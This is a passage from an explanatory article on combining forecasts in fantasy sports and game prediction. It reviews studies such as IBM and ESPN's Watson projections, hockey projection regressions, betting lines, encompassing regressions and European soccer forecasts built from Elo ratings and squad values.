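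How often a weighted average beats a simple one depends on the forecasters. Elliott and Liao generated thousands of random error patterns in which all forecasters were equally accurate and their errors were positively correlated. In the vast majority, ideal weights reduced error by less than 5% compared with the simple average. They also tested 6,648 groups of three economic forecasters on data that had not been used to fit the weights, and the simple average was more accurate in about half.

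Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that the usual tests are too weak to detect a real advantage for fitted weights, and that forecasters can avoid the puzzle by estimating the weights more efficiently. They show this with daily financial returns. *The Simulacrum* (2026) instead trains a neural network on artificial data for which the right weights are known. Both approaches may well improve the weights, but the amount of luck in fantasy football leaves little room for better weights to reduce error.

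When past data are limited, Wang and colleagues recommend either the simple average or weights that ignore the correlations between errors. Bates and Granger had already suggested the second option, which weights each source by the inverse of its past average squared error. These weights are stable, but they are nearly equal because luck adds about the same error to every source. For the five sites above, the best would get 21% of the weight and the worst 19%.

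### A few proven forecasters

A cruder alternative is to drop the weak sources and average the rest equally. In *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), Mannes, Soll and Larrick used simulations and 90 existing data sets to argue for averaging about five judges with good records. With five judges, most of the error cancellation remains, and people who only add noise are left out.

*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Budescu and Chen, chooses forecasters by whether the crowd is more accurate with them than without them. A mediocre forecaster who makes unusual errors can therefore count for more than a good one who agrees with everybody. Among 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, a weighted average of those who improved the crowd's accuracy beat both the simple average and an average weighted by each person's own accuracy.

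Choosing which forecasters to average helps most when many of them are near-copies. In one of Elliott and Liao's simulations, six of eight forecasters make almost identical errors, so a simple average gives that one opinion three-quarters of the weight. Using 100 past cases to find the best group to average lowered the squared error by 12%. But when seven of the eight forecasters were worth keeping, the same search raised the squared error by 5% because it sometimes dropped good forecasters. A manager who sees five sites with suspiciously similar numbers should probably count them as one or two.

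Fantasy sports also provide direct evidence. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri studied Fantasy Premier League managers in the 2012–13 season. Each week a manager names one player as captain, whose points count double. The researchers treated each choice as a vote and asked how many points each week's most popular captain would have earned in total over the 38 rounds, before doubling.

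One study ranked 61,635 managers by predicted quality, using only how long they had played and how well they had finished in earlier seasons. Copying a random manager's captain every week earned 212 points on average, while using the whole group's most popular captain earned about 280. Using the most popular captain among the best-ranked managers earned more than 300 for every group size up to 10,000, and 93% of those 10,000 managers did worse with their own choices. Giving better managers more votes added little.

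## Does combining a statistical model with expert projections improve player forecasts?

In the few direct tests on player forecasts, adding a second source to a good one has usually cut the error by less than 1%. Some researchers report larger gains, but mostly from small samples or from models chosen and scored on the same results. IBM and ESPN ran the most direct test, in which they tried to improve a published expert projection with a model.

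### How the IBM and ESPN system worked

Baughman and colleagues wanted to use what people write and say about players, which ordinary statistical models don't use. Their software collected text from more than 50,000 sources and transcribed podcasts and videos.

The software first had to identify what each text was about. Three people labelled words in 1,200 documents as one of 13 types, such as player, injury or positive tone, and IBM trained a detector on the labels. About 79% of the items the detector marked were correct, and it found 73% of the items it should have marked.

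For each player, the system then searched the collection with a query such as "Tom Brady and Patriots and NFL and Football". If fewer than 50 documents came back, it broadened the query until only the player's name and "NFL" remained. A language model turned the names, topics and keywords in each document into a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses got similar numbers. The system then averaged these lists across the documents to get a numerical summary of the week's coverage of that player.

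IBM tested the language model with analogies such as "Travis Kelce is to the Chiefs as Todd Gurley is to ___." It reported 100% accuracy on these questions, but it counted an answer as correct if the right team was among the model's 500 closest answers, which were less than 1% of the possibilities.

Four neural networks took the summary, the player's biographical details and the tone of the coverage as inputs, and each estimated the probability of one outcome.

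| Outcome | Definition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | Beat ESPN's projection by an unusually large margin | 67% |
| Bust | Fell short of it by an unusually large margin | 55% |
| Playing with an injury | Scored over 15% of the projection while listed as questionable or probable | 77% |
| Meaningful playing time | Scored over 15% of the projection while listed as probable or not listed as injured | 91.4% |

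These accuracies are hard to interpret. Baughman and colleagues estimate that 12% to 16% of players boom in a given week and about 30% bust. A rule that never predicted a boom would be right at least 84% of the time, and one that never predicted a bust would be right about 70% of the time. The networks look poor by comparison, unless IBM measured their accuracy on a sample with far more booms and busts than usual.

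The figures for busts also conflict. The network appears to have predicted a bust for 12% of players, and its "no bust" predictions for the other 88% were right 85.5% of the time. Those correct predictions alone would make its overall accuracy at least 75%, so the 55% accuracy must come from a different set of players.

The last step was a linear regression for each position, which combined the networks' outputs with ESPN's data, including its projection. With invented weights, the formula for receivers might be

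projection = 0.3 + 0.95 × ESPN's projection + 2 × chance of a boom − 1.5 × chance of a bust.

If ESPN projects 14.4 points and the networks give a 20% chance of a boom and a 30% chance of a bust, the result is 0.3 + 13.68 + 0.4 − 0.45 = 13.9 points.

### A gain of 0.03 points

Watson, IBM's brand name for its AI products, appears in the label of the second projection.

| Projection | RMSE | Average squared error |
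|---|---|---|
| ESPN | 6.81 | 46.38 |
| Watson adjusted | 6.92 | 47.89 |
| Combined | 6.78 | 45.97 |

Watson's projection was worse than ESPN's, but combining the two gave an RMSE 0.4% lower than ESPN's alone. The combined projections had an RMSE of 6.78 points, which Baughman and colleagues mistakenly describe as the average miss. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average miss is about 5.4 points.

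As with their within-7-points rates, they do not report how many player-weeks the comparison covers, and the test season was probably 2017. The three figures apply to players projected to score "significant points", with no stated cutoff, and are reported without any measure of uncertainty.

The three RMSEs are still enough to estimate the correlation between ESPN's and Watson's errors. If the combined projection is the best possible weighted average of the two, with weights adding up to 1, the correlation must be about 0.96 and the weights about 69% on ESPN and 31% on Watson. The two projections would typically differ by 2 points for the same player, so combining them would move ESPN's projection by about 0.6 points, for example from 14.4 to 15.0.

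The news signals may have contributed even less. IBM's regression could add a constant to every projection, and its weights did not have to add up to 1, so it could also correct ESPN's bias. If ESPN's projections were 0.64 points too high on average, subtracting 0.64 from all of them would cut the average squared error by 0.64² = 0.41, which is the entire gain. Datascope found a bias of more than twice that size in ESPN's 2014 projections for relevant players. To separate the effect of the news signals from that of the bias correction, IBM would have needed to run the same regression with ESPN's projection as the only input.

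### Could a difference this small be luck?

The same luck affects both forecasts of a player's score, so the right comparison is player by player. Suppose ESPN projects 14.0 points for each of four receivers, and the combined projection is 14.6 for each.

| Result | ESPN's squared error | Combined squared error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 289.0 | 269.0 | +20.0 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
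| 12 | 4.0 | 6.8 | −2.8 |
| 5 | 81.0 | 92.2 | −11.2 |

The squared errors range from 2 to 289, but the differences range from −11 to +20 because most of the luck cancels out. A paired test averages these differences and checks whether the average is significantly different from zero. Economists call this a Diebold–Mariano test, after Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, whose 1995 version allows for forecast errors that are correlated over time.

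For IBM's figures, the average difference is 46.38 − 45.97 = 0.41. If the errors are bell-shaped and the weights are the best possible, the standard deviation of the differences is

√[2 × (6.81⁴ − 6.78⁴)] = 8.7.

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases. With 1,800 independent player-weeks, it is 8.7/√1,800 = 0.205. A gain of 0.41 is therefore two standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for calling a result significant. If each forecaster had projected different players, the comparison would be unpaired and the test would need about 200,000 player-weeks per forecaster.

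Even with 1,800 player-weeks, a real gain of this size would reach the threshold only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,500 player-weeks. A season with 150 relevant players a week has about 2,550, so one or two seasons could be enough to show that the combined projection is better, though few managers would notice the difference.

Player-weeks are not independent. When a quarterback throws a 25-yard touchdown pass, he typically earns 5 points, and the receiver earns 9.5 if the scoring awards a full point per catch. Hunter, Vielma and Zaman (2016), in *Picking Winners in Daily Fantasy Sports Using Integer Programming*, measured similar links in professional hockey. Forwards on the same line, who take the ice together, had positively correlated fantasy scores. Goalies' scores were negatively correlated with those of opposing skaters, because a goal raises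 the skater's score and lowers the goalie's.

This affects the test when one forecaster projects more points than the other for several players in the same game. Suppose the combined projection is a point above ESPN's for both a quarterback and his favourite receiver. A big passing day makes the combined projection look better for both players, but it is only one piece of evidence.

Even an average correlation of 0.01 between the differences for 150 players in the same week makes the variance of their average 1 + 149 × 0.01 ≈ 2.5 times as large as it would be for independent players. The sample needed then rises from 1,800 player-weeks to about 4,500, or nearly two seasons. A simple precaution is to average the differences within each week and treat the weeks as the sample.

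### When the model beats the experts

The Princeton thesis *Inside the Huddle* gives week-by-week results. Its model for each position uses XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. The thesis then blends the model with ESPN's projections in proportions that depend on the player's tier, such as whether he is a likely starter. These are the results for the 2025 regular season.

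| Projection | MAE | Weeks better than ESPN |
|---|---|---|
| ESPN | 3.074 | |
| Model alone | 2.909 | 17 of 18 |
| Model blended with ESPN | 2.907 | 18 of 18 |

If the model and ESPN were equally good, the model would beat ESPN in at least 17 of 18 weeks only about once in 14,000 seasons, so luck is a poor explanation for its lead. The lead was largest for tight ends, at 11.0%.

Blending expert projections with the statistical model reduced the average error by 0.002 points per player-week. Over the season's roughly 8,200 player-weeks, that comes to about 16 points out of a total error of 24,000. The blend also beat ESPN in one more week than the model alone did, but that is no evidence that the blend is better.

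Blending adds nothing when the worse source's errors are too similar to the better one's. For squared error, the best weight on the worse source is zero when the correlation between their errors equals the better RMSE divided by the worse one. If the RMSEs in the thesis have the same ratio as the MAEs, that threshold is 2.909/3.074 = 0.95, close to the correlation of 0.96 that IBM's figures imply. IBM's two sources were nearly equal in accuracy, with a ratio of 0.98, so blending could help slightly. In the thesis, the model was clearly better than ESPN, so their errors had to be less correlated for blending to help, and apparently they weren't.

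The model's inputs help explain why. Variables from the betting market accounted for 40% to 52% of the total gain, depending on the position. Gain measures how much splitting on a variable reduced training error. It is a rough guide to importance, because two variables that carry the same information divide the credit.

Betting lines imply a score for each team. If bookmakers expect 44 points in total and favour Chicago by 2.5, they expect Chicago to score (44 + 2.5)/2 = 23.25 points and its opponent 20.75. The line moves when a quarterback is hurt, so a model that uses the line accounts for the injury even if it has no injury data. A "purely statistical" model that uses betting lines therefore contains the judgement of bookmakers and bettors. An expert who also looks at the lines has less to add to it than to a model built only on past performances.

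The model's ability to predict who would play, mentioned earlier, could by itself produce a lead of this size. The model led by 0.165 points per player in a pool of about 457 players a week. ESPN would fall that far behind if it projected 5.5 points each for 14 players a week who then sat out, while the model projected zero for them and matched ESPN on everyone else. Such errors would recur every week, which fits the model's record of 17 wins in 18 weeks.

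The thesis's MAE of 2.9 and IBM's RMSE of 6.8 are not comparable, because they are different measures and the thesis includes many backups who score close to zero. If 40% of a pool of players have an MAE of 5.4 points, as IBM's players probably did, and the other 60% have an MAE of 1.25, the overall MAE is 2.9. The thesis also leaves out quarterbacks, who tend to score more.

### Combining published projections

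Hunter and his co-authors wanted good inputs for choosing hockey lineups but doubted that they could beat the sites that specialize in projections. Hunter and colleagues therefore combined two sites, Rotogrinders and Daily Fantasy Nerd, collecting both sets of projections about half an hour before each day's contests in late 2015. For skaters (everyone except the goalies), a regression on 10,825 cases gave

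projection = 1.334 + 0.634 × Rotogrinders + 0.282 × Daily Fantasy Nerd.

Both weights are many standard errors from zero, so each site had information that the other lacked. Correlated scores among linemates make the true standard errors larger, but a weight nearly 12 standard errors from zero would still be significant after a large correction. The gain in accuracy was small, however. The regression explained 23.8% of the variation in skaters' scores, and the standard error of Daily Fantasy Nerd's weight, 0.0242, implies that it would have explained about 22.8% without that site. Adding the site therefore reduced the RMSE by about 0.6%, similar to IBM's 0.4%.

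The regression also changed the general level of the projections. When both sites project 3 points for a skater, the formula gives 4.1. The sites may have been about a point too low, or the sample may have left out skaters who did not play. Either way, a regression like this works partly by correcting bias, as in IBM's case.

Adding Daily Fantasy Nerd to Rotogrinders did not help for goalies. In a sample of 565 cases, Rotogrinders had a weight of 0.628 and Daily Fantasy Nerd had a weight of −0.017 (standard error 0.106). Combining the same two sources can therefore help at one position and not at another.

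Baseball has a longer tradition of combining projections, though for whole seasons. FantasyPros' *Most Accurate Fantasy Baseball Projections* (2026) ranked 13 sources for the 2025 season, and two averages took the top places. Zeile, FantasyPros' own simple average of most of the other systems, came first. ATC, which weights its sources by their past accuracy in each category, came second.

The scoring compares each system's errors with those of its rivals. Kyle Schwarber hit a home run in 9.27% of his at-bats (turns batting), so a projection of 8.28% missed by 0.0099. The systems' average miss was 0.023, with a standard deviation of 0.008, so this projection scores (0.0099 − 0.023)/0.008 = −1.6, and lower is better. Averaging the scores over players and categories, then adding the totals for hitters and pitchers, gave these results for the top three systems:

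| System | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Zeile | Simple average | −1.822 |
| ATC | Weighted average | −1.697 |
| THE BAT | Single system | −1.301 |

The simple average ranked first in six of the twelve categories and never below fourth. THE BAT ranked first in two but fell to ninth for pitchers' earned run average. One would expect this pattern, because averaging offsets a source's weak categories more reliably than it improves on its best ones.

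The result warrants caution because FantasyPros both judged the contest and owns the winner, and THE BAT had beaten both averages the year before. The scores are relative, so they do not show how much smaller the errors were. A baseball season also has far more games than a football season, so luck affects the results less and better judgement is easier to see. A weekly football projection should therefore gain less from averaging.

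The choice of expert source also matters. In *Can Fantasy Football Consumers Rely on Player Projections Found on Internet Websites?*, Bojanic, Hillner and Musante compared weekly projections from Fantasy Sharks and NFL.com with a simple model based on each player's average so far. One of the two sites was significantly better than both the other site and the simple model. So a published projection is not always significantly better than an average that anyone can calculate. The study did not test a combination, but the formula for the best weights would probably favour the stronger site heavily.

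The relative accuracy of experts and models can also differ by position. Jayanti compared ESPN's preseason rankings for 2025 with XGBoost models that used past statistics but no betting lines. ESPN ranked running backs and wide receivers more accurately, while the models did about as well or slightly better for quarterbacks and tight ends. ESPN's quarterback ranking was negatively correlated with the final order, and the model's correlation was near zero, so neither was useful for ranking quarterbacks.

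That suggests giving the model more weight at tight end, where the Princeton model also had its largest lead over ESPN. But Jayanti's comparison has only 20 tight ends, and with that few players, a rank correlation typically varies by about 0.23 by chance. It would take more seasons of data to justify using this pattern to set weights.

### Adding opinions from blogs, news and tweets

Several later projects followed IBM in turning commentary into data. *Multi-stream Data Analytics for Enhanced Performance Prediction in Fantasy Football* (Bonello, Beel and colleagues, 2019) added betting odds and blog posts to a statistical model for Fantasy Premier League. For each player, software searched the web with game-specific queries, analysed the top 100 results and estimated whether each writer was positive or negative about him. The model then estimated which players would have a high-scoring week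 and picked a team.

Over the 2018–19 season, the expanded model averaged 63 points a round, against 52 for statistics alone. The season totals were 2,314 and 1,994, a difference of 320 points, or about 8.5 a round rather than the 11 implied by those averages. The paper's conclusion gives the averages as 64 and 54, but even 8.5 points a round is a large gain.

Both models could pick a new team every week, while real managers lose points if they make more than a limited number of changes. Comparing the models with real managers' rankings is therefore unfair, but comparing them with each other is reasonable because they had the same freedom. The main weakness is that one season's teams depend on a few hundred selections, many of which repeat the same player from week to week. Bonello and colleagues do not report how much the weekly gap between the models varied, so it is hard to say how much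 of it is luck.

The share of players whom the models classified correctly fell from 91% to 89% when the extra data was added. This doesn't necessarily mean the models got worse, because few players have a high-scoring week and a model that picked nobody would also classify most of them correctly. The 63 points measure a team's score, not the accuracy of the projections. The gain came from betting odds and blogs together, and the odds alone improved the model, so the gain can't all be credited to the blogs.

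Tweets were no help, because the software could not interpret football slang, spelling mistakes and emoji.

Tamimi and Tran (2025) found much smaller effects in a more recent paper, *Players' Performance Prediction for Fantasy Premier League*. They added the tone of news articles and injury records to match statistics from two seasons, and trained four types of model with and without the additions.

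| Model | Average squared error without news and injuries | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (linear) | 7.06 | 7.06 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 7.05 | 7.04 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 6.95 | 7.21 |
| CNN (neural network) | 6.27 | 5.63 |

Tamimi and Tran emphasize the CNN's improvement, a 5% reduction in RMSE. Almost all of it comes from goalkeepers, for whom the average squared error fell from 7.34 to 4.89. For the other three positions together, the average went from 5.91 to 5.88, and predictions for midfielders got worse. Even for goalkeepers, the LSTM's error was 3.61 with or without the news. Two models were unchanged, one got worse, and one improved mainly at a single position, so the test gives little reason to think that news tone improves point projections in general.

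*Sports Analytics with Natural Language Processing* (Hendricks, 2022), a Harvard master's thesis, reports the largest gain. Its model combined NFL.com's and FantasyData's projections with players' recent averages, weather and the tone of tweets. It used the previous four weeks to project the next one, starting in week 5 of the 2020 season. Its R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.575, compared with 0.444 for NFL.com and 0.493 for FantasyData. These figures imply an RMSE about 13% below NFL.com's and 8% below FantasyData's.

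That is far more than any other test of published projections has found, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Hendricks tried many combinations of 26 variables and kept those that did best on the same weeks used for the final figures, so some of the winning combination's advantage must be luck. Removing the weather and stadium data slightly improved the result, which suggests that the search partly fit noise. The thesis is also inconsistent, since its text gives R² values of 0.575 for the final model and 0.444 for NFL.com, while a table implies 0.706 and 0.575.

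The lineups Hendricks built from the model's projections are another warning sign. They averaged 187.0 points against a projected 156.4. Because of the optimizer's curse, lineups chosen for their high projections should tend to score less than projected. Beating the projection by 30 points a week could mean that some information about the results leaked into the model. A fair test would be to choose the variables first and then score the model on the 2021 season.

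### Knowing who will play

Several of these tests suggest that outside information is most useful for predicting who will play. Much of the Princeton model's lead came from this. Hunter and colleagues' regression for goalies may be another example. When they added the probability of winning the game, the sample fell from 565 cases to 506, and the share of variation explained fell from 8.6% to 1.8%. Adding a variable cannot lower that share on the same cases, so the drop must be due to the 59 missing cases. These may have been goalies who did not start, whose low scores were easy to project.

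However, commentary is not always the best source for predicting who will play. Tamimi and Tran also tried to predict which Premier League players would appear in the next match for more than ten minutes. Adding news tone raised their best model's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%, but simply assuming that everyone who played last time would play again was right 86.2% of the time. The test covered only the last tenth of one month's data, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. They do show that a model has to beat a very simple rule before its predictions of playing time are worth adding to a forecast.

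Specialist estimates, such as the playing-time forecasts that FPL Review has and OpenFPL lacks, may do better. One could multiply a model's projection for a player, assuming he plays, by a specialist's estimate of his chance of playing, as in the earlier example of the sore hamstring. Groos had both systems' projections for the same seven rounds but compared them without testing a combination.

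## Does combining improve forecasts of game results?

The betting line is a public forecast available for almost every professional game, and it is very hard to beat. Player projections have no benchmark this strong. Researchers have compared the line with experts and statistical models for decades, but fewer have tested whether a combination does better.

### A newspaper's ratings, its editor and the line

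In the 1990s *The New York Times* published a statistical rating of every NFL team each week, along with its sports editor's picks for the coming games. *Predicting the outcomes of National Football League games* (Boulier and Stekler, 2003) used both to compare four ways of picking winners over 1,212 games from 1994 to 2000.

The newspaper calculated its ratings, called power scores, from each team's wins and losses, winning margins, game locations and strength of opponents, giving more weight to recent games. The editor could see these ratings and also knew about injuries and the weather. The third method was a naive rule that always picked the home team, and the fourth always picked the betting favourite.

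| Method | Winners picked |
|---|---|
| Betting line | 65.8% |
| Home team | 61.1% |
| Team with the higher power score | 60.8% |
| Sports editor | 59.7% |

The line picked the most winners in each of the seven seasons, although in 1996 it beat the editor only by 63.6% to 63.5%. Over the whole period, it picked about eight more winners a season than the naive rule, a lead too large to put down to chance.

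The power scores did a little better once Boulier and Stekler accounted for home advantage, which matters more than a small difference in rating. They estimated that a team ranked one place above its opponent had a 64% chance of winning at home but only 39% away. This model, refitted each week using only earlier games, picked 61.8% of winners, compared with 64.9% for the betting line on nearly the same games.

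They also built a model that predicted the editor's picks from the power scores and home advantage, then used its predictions as picks. The model was right 61.2% of the time and the editor 60.0%. The gap is small, but it suggests that whatever the editor added to the ratings was mostly noise.

Other experts did better. Boulier and Stekler collected the records of four former NFL players and coaches for 1996 to 1998. The best of them, Cris Collinsworth, picked the winner in about 67% of games, and the worst, Jerry Glanville, in about 59%. The betting line picked about 66.5% in those seasons, but its record omits the first weeks of each season, so the comparison is rough. Collinsworth was also singled out as the best of the four after the results were known, so his record may partly reflect luck.

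*The comparative accuracy of judgmental and model forecasts of American football games* (Song, Boulier and Stekler, 2007) compared experts with statistical systems on a much larger data set of about 31,000 predictions made before the games. An NFL season then had only about 250 games, so each game appears in the data many times, and one upset makes most of the forecasters wrong together. The evidence is therefore weaker than 31,000 independent forecasts would be. *Issues in Sports Forecasting* (Stekler, Sendor and Verlander, 2009) reviewed both studies and reported that the betting line was the most accurate method in every year from 1994 to 2001, correctly predicting about 65% of winners.

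### Why the line is a hard benchmark

The betting line is already a combined forecast. According to Boulier and Stekler, football experts and the Las Vegas odds-makers set the opening line together. Bettors' money then moves it, since anyone with a better model or better information can make money by betting, which pushes the line towards what they know.

Stekler and colleagues write that bookmakers set the line to attract equal money on both sides, while the research blog Data Colada argues that they mainly aim for accuracy, meaning a line that gives each side a 50% chance of winning the bet. The two aims should usually lead to similar lines, because well-informed bettors would bet heavily on one side of an inaccurate line.

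A bettor normally risks $11 to win $10, so he needs to win more than 11/21 of his bets, or 52.4%, to make a profit. Errors in the line that are too small to give him that win rate can persist, because bettors can't profit by correcting them. Larger errors may also exist, since Data Colada reports that a statistical model by Cade Massey and Rufus Peabody has beaten the line on an identifiable subset of games.

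There is some evidence that betting improves the forecast. Stekler and colleagues describe studies of professional basketball that compared the opening line, set early on the day of the game, with the closing line just before it starts. The line often moved a lot during the day, and the closing line was more accurate. Little new information about the teams is likely to emerge in those few hours, so informed bettors were probably correcting mistakes in the opening line. In soccer, bookmakers of that period set odds at the start of the week and did not change them, and several studies found that models contained information missing from the odds.

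The usual check on the line is the calibration regression from earlier, with the actual winning margin in place of a player's score:

margin = a + b × line.

Most studies of American football find no significant departure from a = 0 and b = 1, so a reader can treat the line as an unbiased forecast of the margin. The line still explains only a small part of the variation in margins, because luck has a large effect on the result of a game.

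### Testing whether a second forecast adds anything

A forecast can be worse than the line and still be useful, if it contains something that the line lacks. Economists test for this with an encompassing regression. Suppose the line has the home team winning by 3 and a computer rating has it winning by 7. The regression asks whether, over many games, home teams tend to beat the line when the rating is higher than the line:

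margin − line = slope × (rating − line).

If home teams beat the line by 1 point on average when the rating is 4 points higher than the line, the slope is 0.25. That is also the best weight for the rating in a weighted average, so with a line of 3 and a rating of 7, the best forecast is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 7 = 4. If the slope is zero, the rating adds nothing, and forecasters say the line encompasses it.

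A slope of 0.25 would be hard to detect. Suppose the difference between the margin and the line has a standard deviation of 13 points, and the difference between the rating and the line has a standard deviation of 3. The slope's standard error after n games is then 13/(3√n), so it would take about 1,200 games, or nearly five seasons, for a true slope of 0.25 to be two standard errors from zero. Using the rating would cut the RMSE only from 13 to 12.98.

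Boulier and Stekler tested whether the newspaper editor's picks added anything to a statistical forecast. They used the power scores and home advantage to predict whether the higher-ranked team would win, and then added the editor's pick. The pick's coefficient was positive but only about 1.2 standard errors from zero. The editor also showed no special knowledge of the local teams, since he was right in 54.7% of games involving the Giants or the Jets and 60.5% of the others. These results may understate what he knew, because a pick doesn't show whether the forecaster is nearly certain or just guessing. They did not test whether the power scores would have added anything to the betting line.

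Reade, Singleton and Brown (2020), in *Evaluating Strange Forecasts*, applied encompassing regressions to exact scorelines in the Premier League, such as 2–1. They covered all 760 matches from 2016 to 2018 and compared several sources:

- a statistical model of how many goals each team scores, using team strength, recent form and other match information
- the probabilities implied by bookmakers' odds on each scoreline
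- the picks of players in an online prediction game, treated as a crowd
- the picks of two former international players, Mark Lawrenson for the BBC and Paul Merson for Sky Sports.

For each match, the data has one row for each of 81 possible scorelines, and the outcome is 1 for the scoreline that happened and 0 for the rest. A source's error is the outcome minus the probability the source gave that scoreline. Reade and colleagues tested whether one source's forecasts could predict another's errors. Because the data set is so large, they counted only estimates at least 3.8 standard errors from zero.

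The model's probabilities predicted the bookmakers' errors (an effect 8.8 standard errors from zero), but the bookmakers' probabilities did not predict the model's (1.8). Reade and colleagues conclude that the model already contains the information in the odds and is in a sense better. Lawrenson's picks did predict the model's errors (5.8), so Reade and colleagues recommend combining his picks with the model.

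Both conclusions look too strong. The regressions leave out a source's own forecast, so their results mix missing information with poor calibration. Bookmakers' probabilities were too bunched together, with a calibration slope of 1.16. Scorelines they gave a 10% chance happened about 11% of the time. Any forecast that gives common scorelines higher probabilities will therefore help predict the bookmakers' errors, even if it contains no new information. The model's probabilities were too spread out, with a slope of 0.84, so the scorelines it rated most likely happened less often than it predicted. That tends to hide any information the odds could have added.

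Other figures in the same study favour the bookmakers. After correcting for calibration, the odds explain 6.3% of the variation in outcomes and the model 5.2%. The published results also imply a correlation of about 0.9 between the two sets of probabilities, in which case a regression of the outcomes on both would give the odds a weight of about 1.1 and the model a weight of less than 0.1. This reconstruction suggests that the model adds very little information to the odds.

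The evidence for Lawrenson is also weaker than the regression's standard errors suggest. He picked 92 of the 760 scorelines correctly, or 12.1%, which the regression implies was about 2.2 percentage points more than the model expected. The standard errors appear to assume that every row is equally noisy, but most of the 81 scorelines almost never happen, while the ones Lawrenson picked were plausible results. Over 760 picks with a 12% chance each, the hit rate has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points from luck alone, so his advantage is closer to two standard errors than to six. Picking 1–1 for every match would have been right 83 times, nine fewer than Lawrenson.

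The study gives little support to combining, but it shows how to test whether combining helps. The safest version of the test puts both forecasts in the same regression and includes a constant, as Hunter and colleagues did with their two hockey sites.

### Revising a forecast

An expert who adjusts a statistical projection is also combining two forecasts, the original number and a later opinion. In *Going with your Gut*, Singleton, Reade and Brown (2018) studied what happens when people revise their own forecasts. They followed 150 players of the online prediction game who each forecast the score of all 380 Premier League matches in 2017–18. Players could change a forecast until kickoff, and they changed about 6% of the 57,000 forecasts.

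| Forecasts | Correct scorelines |
|---|---|
| Never revised | 9.3% |
| Revised, first version | 9.2% |
| Revised, final version | 7.7% |

The players would have done better to keep their first picks. Singleton and colleagues found that revising a forecast cut the odds of a correct scoreline by about a fifth, whether they compared forecasts by the same player or forecasts of the same match. The first comparison accounts for the possibility that weaker forecasters revise more, and the second for the possibility that people revise more often when a match is hard to call.

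Revising did not clearly hurt the simpler forecast of a win, draw or loss. When players changed the predicted result, 36.6% of their final forecasts were right, compared with 35.2% of their first ones. Revised forecasts were less accurate on exact scores, which may be partly because players usually raised the number of goals, and high scores are individually less likely. In that season 11.8% of matches ended 1–1 and 8.4% ended 2–1, so a player who changes 1–1 to 2–1 without good reason is less likely to be right.

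The size of the goal errors is more informative for point projections. When players changed their forecast of a team's goals, the revision tended to be in the right direction but went too far. The regression implies that the best forecast was almost exactly halfway from the first number to the revised one for home goals, and 60% of the way for away goals. If a player changed a home team's goals from 1 to 2, the best forecast was about 1.5, the average of the two.

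Players typically made their final forecast about a minute after their first, so most revisions were second thoughts rather than reactions to news. The result is therefore not evidence against updating a projection when news arrives.

Averaging the opinions of different people also has a mixed record in soccer. In Madsen's *Goal-line oracles* (2025), participants predicted how many goals each team would score over a Premier League season. The crowd's combined predictions consistently beat individual ones, but they overrated the six biggest clubs and underrated the others. They were also of limited use for betting profitably against the odds.

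### Match results and squad values in European soccer

Csurilla and Csató (2026) ran the cleanest test of combining two sources to forecast game results. In *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, they forecast matches in the Champions League and the Europa League, the two main competitions between European clubs.

Csurilla and Csató used a regression to forecast the goal difference from each of two sources, allowing for home advantage and the stage of the competition. One source was the club's Elo rating, which rises after a win and falls after a loss by an amount that depends on the opponent's strength. The other was the total market value of the club's players on Transfermarkt, a website whose users estimate what each player is worth. These values reflect people's judgements of players rather than forecasts of matches.

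They fixed both sources before the season, taking the Elo rating on September 1 and the squad value from the previous season. They then combined them in three ways. The joint model puts both sources into one regression. The equal-weight pool makes a separate forecast from each source and averages the two. The third method also starts from the separate forecasts but fits weights and a constant to earlier seasons' results. For the 2024–25 season the formula was

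goal difference = 0.268 + 0.587 × Elo forecast + 0.454 × squad-value forecast.

If the Elo forecast is a home win by 1.0 goals and the squad-value forecast is a home win by 0.6, the equal-weight forecast is 0.8 and the fitted forecast is 1.13.

The test covered 600 matches in the 2023–24 and 2024–25 seasons, and every forecast used only data from earlier seasons. Csurilla and Csató forecast both the actual goal difference and the difference in expected goals. Expected goals add up each shot's chance of going in, which removes some of the luck in finishing. They also forecast the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and scored them with the ranked probability score, which penalizes a forecast more when the result is further from what it favoured. For example, a forecast of 60% home win, 25% draw and 15% away win scores 0.09 if the home team wins, 0.19 for a draw and 0.54 if the away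 team wins. Lower is better in every column of the table, which shows the probability score multiplied by 100.

| Forecast | RMSE, goal difference | RMSE, expected goals | Probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 1.958 | 1.386 | 23.07 |
| Elo ratings | 1.710 | 1.183 | 19.73 |
| Squad values | 1.710 | 1.186 | 19.53 |
| Joint model | 1.698 | 1.173 | 19.54 |
| Equal-weight pool | 1.695 | 1.172 | 19.43 |
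| Fitted weights | 1.686 | 1.168 | 19.48 |

The two sources were equally good at forecasting goal differences, which is the most favourable case for averaging. Even so, averaging them with equal weights cut the RMSE by only 0.9%, and using fitted weights cut it by 1.4%. The gain from equal weighting implies that the two sources' errors had a correlation of about 0.96, the same as the estimate for ESPN's and Watson's player projections.

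Fitted weights had the lowest RMSE, probably because the fit included a constant, which adds about a quarter of a goal to the home team. The weights on the two sources are fairly close to equal. The models seem to have underrated home teams. In the equal-weight pool, home teams won more often than forecast at every level of probability, for example 38% of the time when the average forecast was 31%. For the probability forecasts, Csurilla and Csató fitted a weight but no constant, and the fitted version did slightly worse than equal weights. As with the player projections, part of the gain from fitting came from correcting bias.

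The gains are also uncertain. For goal difference, the equal-weight pool beat each single source by about 1.6 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Its probability score was significantly better than Elo's but not significantly better than that of squad values. The fitted weights were not significantly better than equal weights on any measure.

The best method also changed from one season to the next. In 2023–24, fitted weights had an RMSE of 1.489 for goal difference, against 1.519 for the equal-weight pool. Judging by the totals for both seasons, the two were about level in 2024–25, at roughly 1.80, so the advantage of fitting came from the 238 matches of 2023–24. The joint model had the best probability score in the first season, and squad values alone had the best in the second. The equal-weight pool was not the best in either season but had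 the best score over both combined.

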